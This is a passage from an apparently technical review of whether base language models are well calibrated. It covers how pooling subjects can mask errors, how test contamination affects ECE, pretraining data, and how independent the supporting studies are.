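Pooling subjects can hide miscalibration, however large the test is. Suppose a test has equal numbers of law and biology questions, and a model has 70% confidence in every answer but gets 60% right in law and 80% right in biology. The model is overconfident by 0.10 in law and underconfident by 0.10 in biology, but 70% of the pooled answers are right, so the pooled ECE is zero.

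*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) reports that the base model LLaMA 65B was well calibrated on MMLU as a whole but had a higher ECE on most of the individual subjects. The paper attributes the difference to overconfidence in some subjects cancelling underconfidence in others.

However, chance alone would make ECE higher on single subjects than on all of them together. MMLU has about 250 questions per subject, so a model perfectly calibrated in every subject would have an average ECE of about 7% on a single subject and 0.9% on all of them together. To show that errors in different subjects cancel out, a study would have to find single-subject errors larger than this 7%, or use a comparison less sensitive to chance.

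Comparing average confidence with accuracy in each subject amounts to using a single bin for each subject, which reduces the chance error to about two points. The Gopher paper plotted these numbers and judged the model to be calibrated.

Base models had larger calibration errors on the medical questions of MedMCQA, and the reported spread of those errors was less than one point. This is better evidence that measuring calibration on a mixture can make a model look better calibrated than it is.

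### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmark questions are available online, so models may have seen them during pretraining. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched for benchmark questions in DCLM-baseline, a large public training corpus. It flagged 27.7% of MMLU and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge (school science questions) as contaminated.

Such searches don't show how much a model has learned from the matches. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) warns that all the usual methods can miss contaminated questions and flag clean ones. It estimates that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance. On HellaSwag, both the contamination and the estimated performance gain were high. On MMLU-Pro, so many questions overlapped with the training text that the researchers couldn't estimate the gain.

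*PaCoST* (2024) defines contamination as training that raises the probability of the right answer to a test question. The effect on calibration depends on how much the probability rises. In the example below, a model without the leak would give its top answer to each leaked question a probability of 0.6, its second answer 0.2 and two others 0.1 each. The top answer is right on 60% of the questions and the second answer on the rest. The table shows what happens if the leak multiplies the right answer's probability and the four probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

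| Weight of the right answer multiplied by | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leak) | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| 4 | 100% | 71% | −29 points |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | −2 points |

A weak leak makes the model slightly overconfident on average, because its confidence changes before any of its top answers change. A stronger leak corrects the wrong answers but leaves the model unsure of the corrected ones, so it becomes underconfident. If the model has memorised the answers completely, it is nearly certain and nearly always right.

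Memorising some test questions completely makes a model look better calibrated than it is on new questions. If a model has memorised 28% of a test and has an ECE of 5% on the rest, its overall ECE is about 3.6%. Partial memorisation can lower the measured ECE even further, because underconfidence of 13 points on 28% of the questions would cancel overconfidence of 5 points on the others if the model's confidences were the same in both groups.

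Complete memorisation can't explain all the good results, though. Llama 2 7B answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly, with an ECE of 1.2%. It could have memorised at most 19% of the test, even if it guessed at random on every other question. Its ECE on the remaining questions would then be about 1.5%, which is still very low. This limit is much looser for more accurate models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, which answered 83% correctly.

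*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) provides indirect evidence about the effect of leaked test questions. The study trained Llama 2 models on leaked questions to learn how to recognise contamination, then examined 47 public models. Contamination had raised the models' scores but rarely changed their ranking. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but the finding concerns accuracy rather than calibration.

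*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied confidence that models stated in text. It gave 11 models 751 questions based on actuarial tables and discarded about half of the responses because keywords in the models' written reasoning suggested that they might have memorised the tables. The remaining responses were still overconfident. However, keywords are a crude way to detect memorisation, and stated confidence may behave differently from token probabilities.

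Comparing a base model's calibration on leaked and unleaked questions from the same benchmark would be more informative. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) defines the two quantities needed, the ECE on training examples and the ECE on new ones. OpenAI checked GPT-4's benchmark scores for contamination but did not plot calibration separately for leaked and unleaked questions. It found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally entered the training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

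### Whether base models still learn only from ordinary text

Developers may also put questions and answers into pretraining on purpose. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the base model was trained on the kind of problem in that benchmark. Cao and colleagues suspect that newer model families have a late stage of pretraining, called midtraining, on better and less varied text. But the developers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have not published the details of their training, so outsiders cannot check how much of the training text resembled exam questions or instructions.

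The theoretical reason to expect calibration would still hold with such data, because the model still trains on log loss. The data could even strengthen that reason. If one kind of question makes up a thousandth of the training text instead of a millionth, correcting the model's confidence on those questions lowers the average loss a thousand times as much, so the model is more likely to learn the correction.

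Some late training data could have the opposite effect. A model trained on answers written by another language model learns to predict those answers, including the mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that synthetic data was one of the main causes of miscalibration in instruction tuning. Training several times on a small set of answers can also make a model overconfident.

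Instruction data in pretraining thus affects the interpretation of the results more than their validity. A recent base model that is calibrated on exam questions may have become so by learning to predict ordinary text or by training on similar questions. Pythia, whose training text is public, is the clearest example of a model trained on ordinary text. It was well calibrated on held-out text, but its accuracy on MMLU was so close to chance that its low ECE there is not very informative.

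A researcher could separate the two explanations by measuring one model's ECE just before and just after the late stage of pretraining. Wang and colleagues had checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Marin, but they studied how well the models ranked their answers, not the models' calibration.

### Frontier base models

Developers seldom release the base versions of their strongest models. The open base models in the main question-answering tests have at most about 72 billion parameters. For larger base models, the evidence is mostly DeepMind's 2021 chart for Gopher and OpenAI's 2023 plot for GPT-4.

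Outsiders can usually test only the assistants built from these models. In one experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, like the open assistants, assigned a higher P(True) to an answer presented as its own than to the same answer presented as the user's. The difference was about eight percentage points. We can't infer anything about the base model from this result, because post-training can change calibration so much.

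When open models answered directly, their calibration did not get worse with size or accuracy. Larger base models are therefore likely to be calibrated on familiar kinds of questions too, if their developers pretrain them in a similar way. Outsiders can't tell whether the pretraining is similar without knowing the training data.

### How much the agreement between studies proves

The best argument that base models are calibrated is that the studies supporting this claim have different weaknesses, so no single flaw explains all of their results. Anthropic searched for a good format, but *Mind the Gap* used a plain one. OpenAI tested a single model, while Nakkiran and colleagues tested 28 base models. The probabilities of answer letters might reflect practice on exams, but the frequencies of free-text answers were also calibrated.

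The experiments also broadly match the theory. Base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, but models are often miscalibrated after reinforcement learning or when they write out their reasoning before answering. A bias that made every model look well calibrated would not produce these differences.

The studies are less independent than their number suggests, however. Most use models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, and many use MMLU. If MMLU questions leaked into the training data of all these models, comparing their results would not reveal it. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, but these cover only four datasets, and many test different versions of the same models.

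Studies can also appear to agree because they measure different things. Müller and colleagues report that answer frequency is well calibrated even when post-trained models reason at length. They present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' work, although that work found that post-trained models were miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned.

Part of the explanation may be that one of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when a model is not well calibrated. For example, if bins with confidences of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% have accuracies of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1, although the average error is 12 percentage points. They also report ECE.

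The theory is hard to refute with a single bad result, because its defenders can say that a miscalibrated base model could not predict its own answers or that the questions were unlike its training text. The probe that Nakkiran and colleagues trained can test the first explanation without an answer key, but there is no comparable test for the second. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each benchmark resembles a reasonably large part of the training text, and for most models outsiders cannot see that text. So when base models are poorly calibrated on Natural Questions or MedMCQA, it is unclear whether the theory is wrong or doesn't apply.
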